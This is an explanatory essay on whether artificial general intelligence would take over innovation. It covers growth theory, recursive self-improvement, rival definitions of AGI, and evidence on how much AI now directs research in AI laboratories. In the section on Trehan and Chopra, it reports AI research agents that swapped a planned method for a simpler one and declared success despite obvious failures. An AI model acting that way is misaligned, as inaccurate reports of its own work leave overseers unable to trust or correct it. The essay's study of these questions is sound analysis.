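# Artificial general intelligence as the point at which AI takes over innovation

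## The claim and the economics behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several competing definitions. In arguments about economic growth, it often means AI that can do every research task, including choosing what to study, at least as well as human researchers and at no greater cost. The associated claim is that such AI would take over innovation, the production of new ideas and methods that let an economy or an AI system do more with the same inputs. The pace of innovation now depends heavily on the number and skill of the people working on it. If AI could do all of that work, the pace would depend on the amount and quality of AI. Because research also produces better AI, each advance would help bring about the next, and innovation would accelerate without anyone directing it.

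The claim joins a well-established piece of growth economics to a speculation about machines that dates from 1965.

### Why economists credit growth to ideas

Most inputs to production serve one user at a time. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) gives the example of a worker who becomes more productive when she gets a computer. Doing the same for a million workers takes a million computers. But someone has to write a spreadsheet program only once, and a million workers can then use it at the same time. Economists call ideas "nonrival" for this reason, and Jones also calls them "infinitely usable". A country's income per person therefore depends on its machines *per person* but on its *total* stock of ideas.

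A factory owner can double output by building a second factory with identical land, machines and number of workers. The second factory can use the same design as the first, so doubling the physical inputs is enough to double output. Doubling them while also improving the design more than doubles it. Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on this property in 1990 and later received a Nobel Prize for the work.

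New ideas come from people who look for them. In the simplest version of the theory Jones sets out, income per person depends on the number of researchers, so its long-run growth depends on how fast that number grows.

Any such theory has to explain a remarkably steady record of growth. US output per person has grown by around 2 percent a year for 150 years, doubling about every 35 years. Electricity, industrial chemistry and computers all arrived during that time, yet they are hard to find on a chart of growth, as the economist Matt Clancy remarks in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Because growth has been so steady, 2 percent is the usual benchmark for claims of acceleration. Besiroglu, for instance, reserves "explosive" for growth at ten times the past century's rate or more, sustained for at least a decade. Ten years of growth at 20 percent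 would raise output per person by about as much as ninety years at 2 percent.

Steady growth has required much more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared US productivity growth with research effort, decade by decade. They measured research effort by dividing national spending on research, software and other intellectual products by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives a rough count of the researchers the money could hire. By this measure, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen somewhat, so growth per researcher is down by a factor of 41.

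The count leaves out research done abroad, which also benefits the United States, but Bloom and colleagues expect that including it would show the same pattern. They also find the pattern in individual technologies, where research input and output are easier to match. For decades, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

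So growth has held steady because the research workforce kept expanding, which it cannot do indefinitely. In Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about a fifth of US growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of the world's people doing research. None of these trends can continue forever. The share of people doing research, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent. Jones concludes that growth could slow markedly, and then considers what might prevent it. One possibility is using talent that the world has so far wasted, in poor countries and among women kept out of science. Another is AI that helps or replaces researchers.

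Besiroglu argues that the supply of "digital workers" can grow faster than the human population, which cannot grow by more than a few percent a year. Digital workers are computations on chips, and anyone with enough money can have more chips made. On this view, AI differs from electricity or the computer because it could increase the supply of researchers, which growth theory treats as scarce.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes both an acceleration scenario and a more sober one that he calls "business as usual". Machines have been taking over human tasks for 150 years without any speed-up in growth. Perhaps the great inventions of that period kept growth from slowing, and AI will be the latest of them, keeping growth at 2 percent for some further decades.

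### How an AI model improves

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, computers run the function on a vast number of examples, compare each output with the desired one, and shift the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

A model's capability depends partly on computing power, or compute, especially the amount used to train it. In 2023 Besiroglu reported that the compute used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade. Capability also depends on data, including text, code, images, and records of attempts at a problem marked as successes or failures.

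The remaining ingredient is algorithmic efficiency, which describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method reaches the old level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. The developer can then use less compute or, more often, use the same amount and get a stronger model. A better method is an idea in the economist's sense, since it can improve every later training run at no extra cost. Chips, by contrast, are ordinary goods, because a chip running one job is unavailable for another.

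Running a trained model is called inference, and it uses compute for every answer the model gives and every hour it spends on a programming task. The expensive training happens once, after which the developer can run as many copies at once as the available chips allow. These copies can be thought of as a research workforce, whose size is roughly the compute set aside for inference divided by the compute that one copy needs.

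AI research also needs compute for experiments, because testing a training method usually means training a model with it. Training, experiments and inference therefore all use the same stock of chips. From here on, "research effort" means the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and the compute used in experiments.

The claim centres on a feedback loop. Copies of a model work on AI research and find a more efficient training method, which yields a more capable model from the same chips. Copies of the new model do better research and find the next method sooner. This process, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they intend to use their models to develop the next ones, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

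### From Good's machine to growth theory

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described the loop in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines", those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote the line often omit.

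The argument leaves open how much better each machine is than the one before and how long the next takes to design. If every generation brought half the improvement of the last, the sequence could continue forever, but the total improvement would always be less than twice the first. Much of the later literature is an attempt to fill this gap.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge extended the claim from the design of machines to technology as a whole. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argues that progress will be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that it will include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He draws an analogy with evolution, in which natural selection tests solutions in the world, one generation at a time, while people can test them in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that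 ran such tests at far higher speeds would have a similar advantage over people. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

Twenty years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's argument into a question about quantities. He asked how much a system gets back when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, which he called the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. While *k* was below 1, the neutron count rose a little each time the physicists pulled out a control rod, then levelled off. When *k* reached 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down.

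Yudkowsky uses the reactor only as a simple starting point and does not claim that minds work the same way. But the analogy separates three cases that Good treated as one. Returns below the threshold would produce what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", returns slightly above it would produce a gradual acceleration, and returns far above it would produce an explosion. He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, which could happen without any machine smarter than a person.

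Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest phase of at least 200 years of automation, and then apply the same analysis to research. They model the production of new ideas as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Machines have long done some of these tasks, such as analysing data, solving equations and helping to sequence genomes. The paper examines what happens to economic growth as machines take on a larger share of the tasks, and what happens if machines do them all.

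In a model of this kind, growth can accelerate even if AI merely replaces human researchers, provided that the economy can keep adding to its stock of such AI. Superhuman intelligence, like that of Good's machine, is therefore only one of several routes to accelerating growth. The model also shows how the argument could fail, and Aghion and colleagues name three kinds of obstacle: tasks that AI cannot do, ideas that get harder to find as research proceeds, and essential inputs that improve slowly however clever the researchers are.

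### The argument in five premises

Taken apart, the claim that AGI takes over innovation rests on five premises.

1. **Research effort produces innovation.** New ideas come mainly from work aimed at finding them, so more of that work brings more ideas. This is the premise that the claim takes over from growth economics.

2. **AI could supply that effort without human direction.** Direction means setting the goals of research, choosing among ideas and judging results. Machines have carried out parts of research for decades while people did the directing, and as long as people must do it, their number and their hours still limit the whole.

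3. **Better AI means more effective research effort.** An advance in AI has to make the AI researchers more productive, or cheaper to run and so more numerous. Extra numbers help only so far as the work divides into useful parts that many researchers can do at once, a condition that Epoch AI examines in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

4. **The gain outruns the growing difficulty of new ideas.** The record since the 1930s suggests that each further step takes more research than the last. For progress to accelerate, each step must add more to research capacity than the next step adds to the difficulty. This is Yudkowsky's threshold in economic dress.

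5. **Whatever stays unautomated does not hold the rest back.** Innovation also takes laboratory work, construction, clinical trials and permits. The premise allows some of these to remain slow, so long as faster work elsewhere can make up for them.

The conclusion is that innovation accelerates without people.

The first three premises together establish only that a loop exists, in which AI research improves the AI that does the research. Such a loop can fade as easily as accelerate, and the fourth premise rules out fading. The fifth extends the result from the work AI can do to innovation as a whole. Someone can therefore accept that AI will soon do most of the research inside AI companies and still reject the conclusion, because they think ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or that the pace of medicine will still depend on how long clinical trials take.

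## What AGI means when the argument is about growth

The argument about growth depends on a system that can do research. Most definitions of AGI use other criteria, such as the variety of tasks a system can handle or the money it earns, and a system could meet several of these definitions while innovation went on as before. The implications of a forecast of "AGI by 2030" for growth are therefore unclear unless the forecaster explains which definition it uses.

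### Range, work and effects

The most familiar definitions of AGI are based on range of ability. Around 2007 the researcher Ben Goertzel promoted the term as a contrast to "narrow" AI, such as a program that can only play chess, as the writer Benjamin Todd recounts in *Do we already have AGI?* *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, made the idea more precise by rating systems on how many tasks they can do and how well they do them compared with people. The performance scale runs from "emerging" AGI, which matches unskilled people across a range of non-physical tasks, to "superhuman" AGI, which outperforms every skilled person, according to *AGI*, a short survey by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. In between, "competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled people and "expert" AGI the 90th. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind,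 requires an AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's report "'It's Soon'" (October 2026).

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty co-authors replaced the vague "wide range" of tasks with a list of ten cognitive abilities. On their scale, where 100 percent is the human level, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Todd notes that the model came close to people in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but fell far short in speed, memory, vision and hearing.

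Such a score is a poor guide to research ability. Hearing matters little when looking for a better training method, so a system could score well below 100 percent and still do all of AI research. Todd guesses that a system could also reach 100 percent and still lack abilities that are hard to test. Range definitions also tend to leave out physical tasks, although much of chemistry and biology happens at a laboratory bench.

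OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that for almost any job, an employer would rather hire the AI than a person. METR quotes a 1997 definition with a similar basis, which required systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

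That is a demanding standard, but the word "most" means a system could meet it without doing research, which the growth argument depends on. Researchers are a small part of the workforce, so a system that outperformed people at accounting, sales and legal work could satisfy the charter without being able to plan an experiment. It would make existing work cheaper and so raise output, perhaps by a lot, but new ideas would still come from people. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

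Other definitions are based on AI's effects on a company or the world. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns $100 billion. METR gives the figure as profit, while Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives it as revenue, a much easier target for a company with high costs. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has named growth of 10 percent a year as the mark of true AGI. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

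### Why effects make the prediction circular

If someone defines AGI as AI that raises world growth to 10 percent a year, their prediction that AGI will speed up growth is true by definition. A system that did all the world's research would not count as AGI if growth stayed at 2 percent. It would still be uncertain whether new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, but this uncertainty and others like it are harder to notice when they are part of the question of whether AGI will ever exist.

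"Transformative AI" has the same problem. As Todd remarks, the term doesn't indicate which systems would be transformative. It does cover a system that is superb at science but useless at most other jobs, which a range definition would exclude. It also suits someone who only wants to forecast when the world will change, without settling what causes the change. But anyone arguing that AI will cause the change needs to describe the AI independently of its effects.

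The $100 billion clause avoids circularity, because profit is different from growth, but it fails because it has almost no connection to research. A company could make that profit from subscriptions and advertising with a model that never produced a new idea. A system that could do all research might earn its owner much less if competitors offered the same service and drove down the price.

### Definitions built on research

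In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, to avoid some of the connotations of "AGI". It refers to AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA need not be a single system or be good at anything else. Karnofsky imagined some AIs writing papers and others criticising designs or judging whether a result was original, with "manager" AIs dividing up the work. With PASTA, the number of people would no longer limit the pace of innovation.

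Karnofsky's wording is close to what the growth argument needs, but it depends a little on the outcome, because an activity belongs on his list if faster progress requires it. If the acceleration did not happen, a defender could always reply that AI still couldn't do some required activity. A list of the tasks that researchers do today is safer, because anyone can check it before the acceleration starts.

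*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) applies the idea to AI research and development alone. Its "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", or ASARA, handle the whole cycle, from formulating questions and designing experiments to building, testing and refining new systems. The definition doesn't require them to know any law or medicine.

Forecasters also distinguish stages in the automation of AI research. The AI Futures group, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, separates an "Automated Coder", which could replace a project's entire software engineering staff, from a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could fully automate the research. As a practical test of whether AI has automated AI research, Todd suggests asking whether progress would slow more if a company stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers. Ordinary computers fail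 this test because they would discover nothing without researchers. But an AI could pass while people still did much of the work, so the test marks when AI matters more than people, which may be well before AI can do the research alone.

The most exact definition comes from economics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that research has reached "automatability" when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. The paper adds that research might not be automated even then, because companies may be slow to adopt the technology or regulation may require people to do the work.

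### The growth sense in four parts

A well-known survey asked experts when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This wording contains nearly everything the definition needs. Taken literally, it sets four conditions, on scope ("every task"), quality ("better"), cost ("more cheaply") and independence from people ("unaided"). Karnofsky quotes it in *Weak point in "most important century"* and suspects that some respondents had a weaker kind of AI in mind.

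In arguments about growth, AGI must meet all four conditions, but only in research, including choosing what to study. It needs only to match people, whereas the survey required machines to outperform them. Like PASTA, it may be one system or many.

This definition covers *every* research task because a small gap could matter a great deal. Karnofsky considers AI that automates 99 percent of what scientific progress requires. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for a regulator. The remaining 1 percent could then limit how fast the rest proceeds. The definition therefore also includes the physical research tasks that range definitions leave out.

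In the growth sense of AGI, how good AI has to be depends on the task. It has to match the best researchers at work that only they can do. If a few exceptional people produce most of the important ideas in a field, a million copies of an average researcher may not replace them.

AI that did every task cheaply but worse than people would still be useful in some fields. In programming and much of mathematics, it could make thousands of attempts and keep the few that pass a check. In fields where each check requires a year-long experiment, testing the bad ideas would use up the laboratory's time.

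Independence means that the research would go just as well without people, even if people are still involved. Keep the Future Human similarly describes "full" AGI as doing everything the most capable people do with "no needed help or oversight". A company could still supervise such a system closely, for safety or out of habit, without changing what it can do.

The importance of each condition is easiest to see in a system that lacks it.

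**A system that could do all AI research but no biology** would be ASARA. The loop that Good described could run, because improving AI takes only the abilities relevant to AI. Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's capabilities into "narrow" ones, which help to improve algorithms, and "broad" ones, which raise economic output. In their model, algorithmic efficiency can keep accelerating while the economy does not. They find this split plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, whereas a lack of data could hold AI back in other practical areas. AI methods would then improve rapidly while medicine advanced at roughly its old pace, apart from what it gained from better tools.

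The split might not last. An automated AI researcher could build systems that do biology, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress may eventually spread to work whose results are harder to verify. Karnofsky argues that even if the split lasts, a few fields might be enough for explosive growth. If AI could develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, robots for mining and manufacturing, and space probes, the supply of energy, materials and computing power could soar even if AI never learned to do most other jobs. How much a gap in AI's abilities matters therefore depends on which tasks it can't do.

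**An AI could be as good as a researcher but cost a hundred times as much.** Suppose a human researcher costs $300,000 a year and an equivalent AI costs $30 million. A budget of $300 million would pay for a thousand people or ten AIs, so the AI would be used almost exclusively for problems that people could not solve, or could not solve quickly enough. Innovation would barely change at first. But if the AI's cost halved every year, the gap would close in under seven years, which makes cost the least durable of the four obstacles.

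Even if AI cost the same as human researchers, there would be no sudden jump, since a given budget would buy the same amount of research as before. But a shortage of talented people would no longer limit what a larger budget could buy. Companies could keep buying more research for as long as they could buy chips, and any further fall in cost would enlarge the workforce.

Many descriptions of AGI would cover a system that can do every desk job but needs people to decide what it works on. METR, for its own purposes, uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even when a project takes months. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could hire for almost any remote job. Neither description specifies who decides what the AI works on.

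Such a system could greatly increase innovation. If researchers now spend a tenth of their time choosing problems and judging results, handing over the rest would let each of them direct up to ten times as much work. After that, the number of people able to direct research, which grows slowly, would again limit innovation. Cunningham and colleagues mention "lack of taste" as one reason AI might be able to help with only some parts of research. Todd similarly distinguishes AI as a tool, which makes people more productive, from AI as an independent agent, which is more like an addition to the workforce.

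A system that could do everything but was illegal to use would do nothing for innovation. It would still be AGI in the growth sense, because it has every ability the definition requires. If a system counted as AGI only once it had taken over research, "AGI takes over innovation" would again be true by definition. Separating ability from use shows that the claim also depends on companies, hospitals and governments handing the work over.

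The boundary between missing ability and slow adoption is not always sharp. Karnofsky points out that AI as clever as people might fail at some tasks, such as recruiting patients for a clinical trial, because people do not instinctively trust it. Since the obstacle is people's attitude, it makes more sense to count such a failure as slow adoption than as a missing ability.

How much the distinction matters in practice depends on how quickly use follows ability. A January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, deliberately includes use in its preferred milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This means AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots they need, that could keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. If people still maintained the power plants, the world would not have reached the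 milestone, even if AI could have learned to do the job. The post predicts a short gap between ability and use because AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers would race to automate. It says regulation, culture and physical obstacles would probably delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years.

Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious and think political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since the shorter estimate covers only the AI industry. An AI company can change its training code without the kind of approval a drug company needs to sell a new medicine.

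### The dispute over whether AGI already exists

Early in 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball described Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, as basically AGI, or at least as meeting OpenAI's definition. The post in Planned Obsolescence replied that there was useful cognitive work the model could not do, such as running a vending machine at a profit, and that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

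Both sides were using the charter's definition, which allows both answers. Suppose a model can do three quarters of the tasks in every office job but cannot hold any of those jobs alone. Whether it does most economically valuable work depends on whether one counts tasks or jobs. The post concedes that people interpret phrases like "virtually all" cognitive tasks very differently.

Todd was responding to people on the social network X who thought that Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI. He disagreed because AI was still worse than almost all humans at some things, including projects that last more than a few days, simple web navigation, and dealing with people who are trying to cheat it. A common reply is that AI already has the raw intelligence and lacks only "scaffolding", the software that turns a model into an agent. Todd thinks some of the gaps are in the underlying skills, and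 adds that AGI doesn't exist yet if the right scaffolding still has to be built.

Parts of that list soon became outdated. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can work directly in ordinary software. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the model's results. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it.

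At the launch, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the announcement with the charter's definition, which Brockman did not rely on. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler takes this reply as proof that AGI has become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

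It also points out that the Navier–Stokes proof came from a different system, so the proof cannot show that Astra is AGI. That is fair, but it hardly matters for growth, because several systems that together did all research would have the same effect as one system that did it alone.

Researchers who have thought about AGI for decades also disagree, partly because they care about different things. Musser spoke to three of them for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cares about generality, which pocket calculators lack even though they are superhuman at arithmetic. The first large language models were general, though barely articulate, so on his view AGI arrived several years ago. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than current models need. Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could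 do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

These views have different consequences for growth. If AGI has existed since the first language models, then generality alone is not enough to take over research, because those models could not do it. Bach's complaint matters mainly because of cost, since a system that had to read the entire internet could still do research if it was cheap enough to build and run. Goertzel's complaint is more central, because finding promising ideas is itself a research task. The Navier–Stokes proof, if it is correct, is evidence against him on solving problems, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can choose what to study, because mathematicians had posed that problem long before.

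Todd worries that announcing AGI too early makes people complacent, since they will ask why so little has changed if AGI is such a big deal. That question confuses two definitions of AGI, very general AI and AI that can do all research. Steady growth after the first arrives would not disprove the claim that the second would speed growth up. Planned Obsolescence shows how far apart definitions of AGI can be. It considers a self-sufficient AI population more likely than not within ten years, and expects that many people who believe AGI is already here would find that crazy.

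Brockman's picture of an "AGI era" still has people in charge of the work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he describes software engineers becoming directors who supply "the vision, the judgment, the feedback", and insists that human oversight and control must last forever. If people supply the vision and judgment because the models cannot, Astra falls short of AGI in the growth sense. But if the models could do it and people keep the role by choice, human direction is a policy that a company or government could later give up.

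## What it means for research to run without human direction

The directors in Brockman's picture could supervise AI more or less closely. One might choose a question on Monday and read the answer on Friday, while another corrects an AI assistant every ten minutes. Both direct research, but the first could run dozens of projects at once and the second could barely run two. Whether AI can take over innovation therefore depends more on how much human judgement each piece of research still needs than on whether a person is involved.

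### Tasks, methods and goals

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compares the progress of the company's Claude models to an employee's career there. New employees usually start with tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing an export button. With experience they get goals, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and choose the method themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Research in general has the same three levels: carrying out a set task, choosing the method, and choosing the goal.

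The line between the top two levels is blurry because the same task can be a method for a company and a goal for one of its teams. Cleaning up the training data, for example, is one way for a company to get a better model, but it is the goal of the team assigned to do it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 someone will be able to tell an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and leave it to do the rest, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A person would still choose the overall goal, but the choice would take a few seconds and leave thousands of smaller goals to the AI. The number of people available to direct research would therefore no longer limit it.

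Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown. The O\*NET database lists the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, and economists use it to track automation. Its descriptions are too broad to show how much of AI research is automated, so Epoch AI made its own list of more than sixty tasks, grouped into six phases. The examples of judgement in the right-hand column are illustrative.

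| Phase | What it covers | A judgement it can involve |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether to drop a project that has stalled |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Which experiment would test an idea most cheaply |
| Build | Code and datasets | Which examples to leave out of the data |
| Run | Training runs, evaluations, hardware, service to users | Whether to stop a run that is going wrong |
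| Analyse | Experiments, models, work done elsewhere | Whether to trust a surprising result |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Which findings colleagues need to hear about |

People choose goals mainly in the "decide" phase and methods mainly in the "design" phase, and most of the building and running is execution. But direction also includes judging results in the "analyse" phase, and even a routine training run can require a decision. If an AI wrote all the code and ran all the experiments, people would still have a lot of directing to do.

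Epoch AI split up the tasks that seem to need good judgement more finely than the others, because people disagree about when AI will manage them. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe. Epoch AI acknowledges that its list is limited because it describes how people do research. AI systems might never need to write a memo summarising their findings, for example, or might make progress in a way that looks nothing like current research. A task that only people can do might then stop mattering.

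### Being needed and being in charge

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI completes most of the task while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

A person who approves an AI's experiment plans may or may not be improving the research. Suppose a researcher reviews 200 plans a month and rejects 40. If most of those 40 would have wasted time, the research would go worse without her. If her rejections are no better than chance, the research doesn't need her, and AI already has the independence that the growth sense of AGI requires. Her employer may still want her to have a veto so that she can stop a dangerous experiment.

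OpenAI's targets differ in roughly this way. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research "intern", which carries out well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI "researcher" working "under human supervision". In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) describes the researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. If it could do that well, people would supervise it without having to direct it. Kahn also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thinks the core challenge is to automate AI research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". He treats the human role as something to preserve, which suggests he thinks research could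 proceed without it.

Research can depend on people even when they seem only to approve the AI's work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper, using models from 2025. One produced a paper good enough for a conference that required AI systems as first authors. On the conference's checklist, Trehan and Chopra credited AI with at least 95 percent of the experimental design, the execution and the writing. They described their own role in the design as "high-level approval".

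Yet people had chosen the areas to search, and they also picked the four ideas. The selection process began with more than 135 papers, and before choosing, they asked the researchers who wrote the papers behind each idea whether it was any good. The other three attempts failed. The system had a module for deciding what to do when an experiment went wrong, but people ended most of the failed experiments.

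They had good reason to. In one project, the training program ran out of time after completing 1 percent of its steps. The agent then replaced the planned method with a simpler, standard one, which would have run but no longer tested the idea. Agents also declared success despite obvious failures. Someone who only approved final reports might have missed both problems, so AI's share of the work is weak evidence of whether the work could have gone ahead without people.

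### Who decides inside the laboratories

The AI researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* all expected automation over the next five years to focus on tasks such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. By 2026, the leading laboratories had data on the question.

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced between January and August 2026 by Epoch AI's phases. Every category of work grew. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs also grew notably later. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

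The small share for planning is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how much text the agents wrote. A decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the code for an experiment can run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made all of OpenAI's decisions, planning might make up little of their text. The figure mostly confirms what OpenAI reports directly about who sets the priorities.

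OpenAI's data on interventions are more informative. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, over half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. But the count may include interventions where the person had changed their mind about what the agent should do, which don't show that the agent needed help.

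Anthropic reports better numbers, but the two companies' figures cover different tasks and different judges, so they can't show whose models need less help. On the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the work, counting it as a success if it needed no corrections. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. The two companies' figures suggest that AI can often choose the method for a task that takes a few hours, but Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals.

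Anthropic also tested judgement more directly. Its researchers reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which a colleague and Claude had investigated an open-ended problem, such as a model's poor score on a test. They found 129 moments at which the colleague took a wrong turn before getting back on track. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, was judged to have the better idea 51 percent of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent.

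Since Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, the test was much easier than competing with a researcher's typical choices. To check whether the judge preferred Claude's suggestions regardless of quality, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

If the 20 percent figure applies to Mythos Preview, a rough calculation from the two results suggests that the model would have the better idea at more than half of all moments only if researchers went wrong at more than two thirds of them, which they presumably don't. A model like this would be a poor replacement for a researcher but would still be useful to one, since it could sometimes improve on even good choices and a person can ignore its bad suggestions. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months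 still matters, because much of research consists of such next steps. However, these steps are choices of method in investigations that people had decided to begin.

### Nine agents on one open problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents much more freedom. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, in which a weak model has to teach a strong one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it recovers the whole performance gap, meaning the strong model does as well as it would have after training on the correct answers.

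Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then recovered 97 percent in five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The agents came up with the ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings in a forum. According to *When AI builds itself*, the only meaningful role people played was setting the direction.

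People played a substantial role, choosing the problem, the two models, the data and the scoring. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that they deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it has a single, objective measure of success. The comparison also favours the agents, who had far more working hours and were free to invent methods, while the two human researchers were adjusting existing ones.

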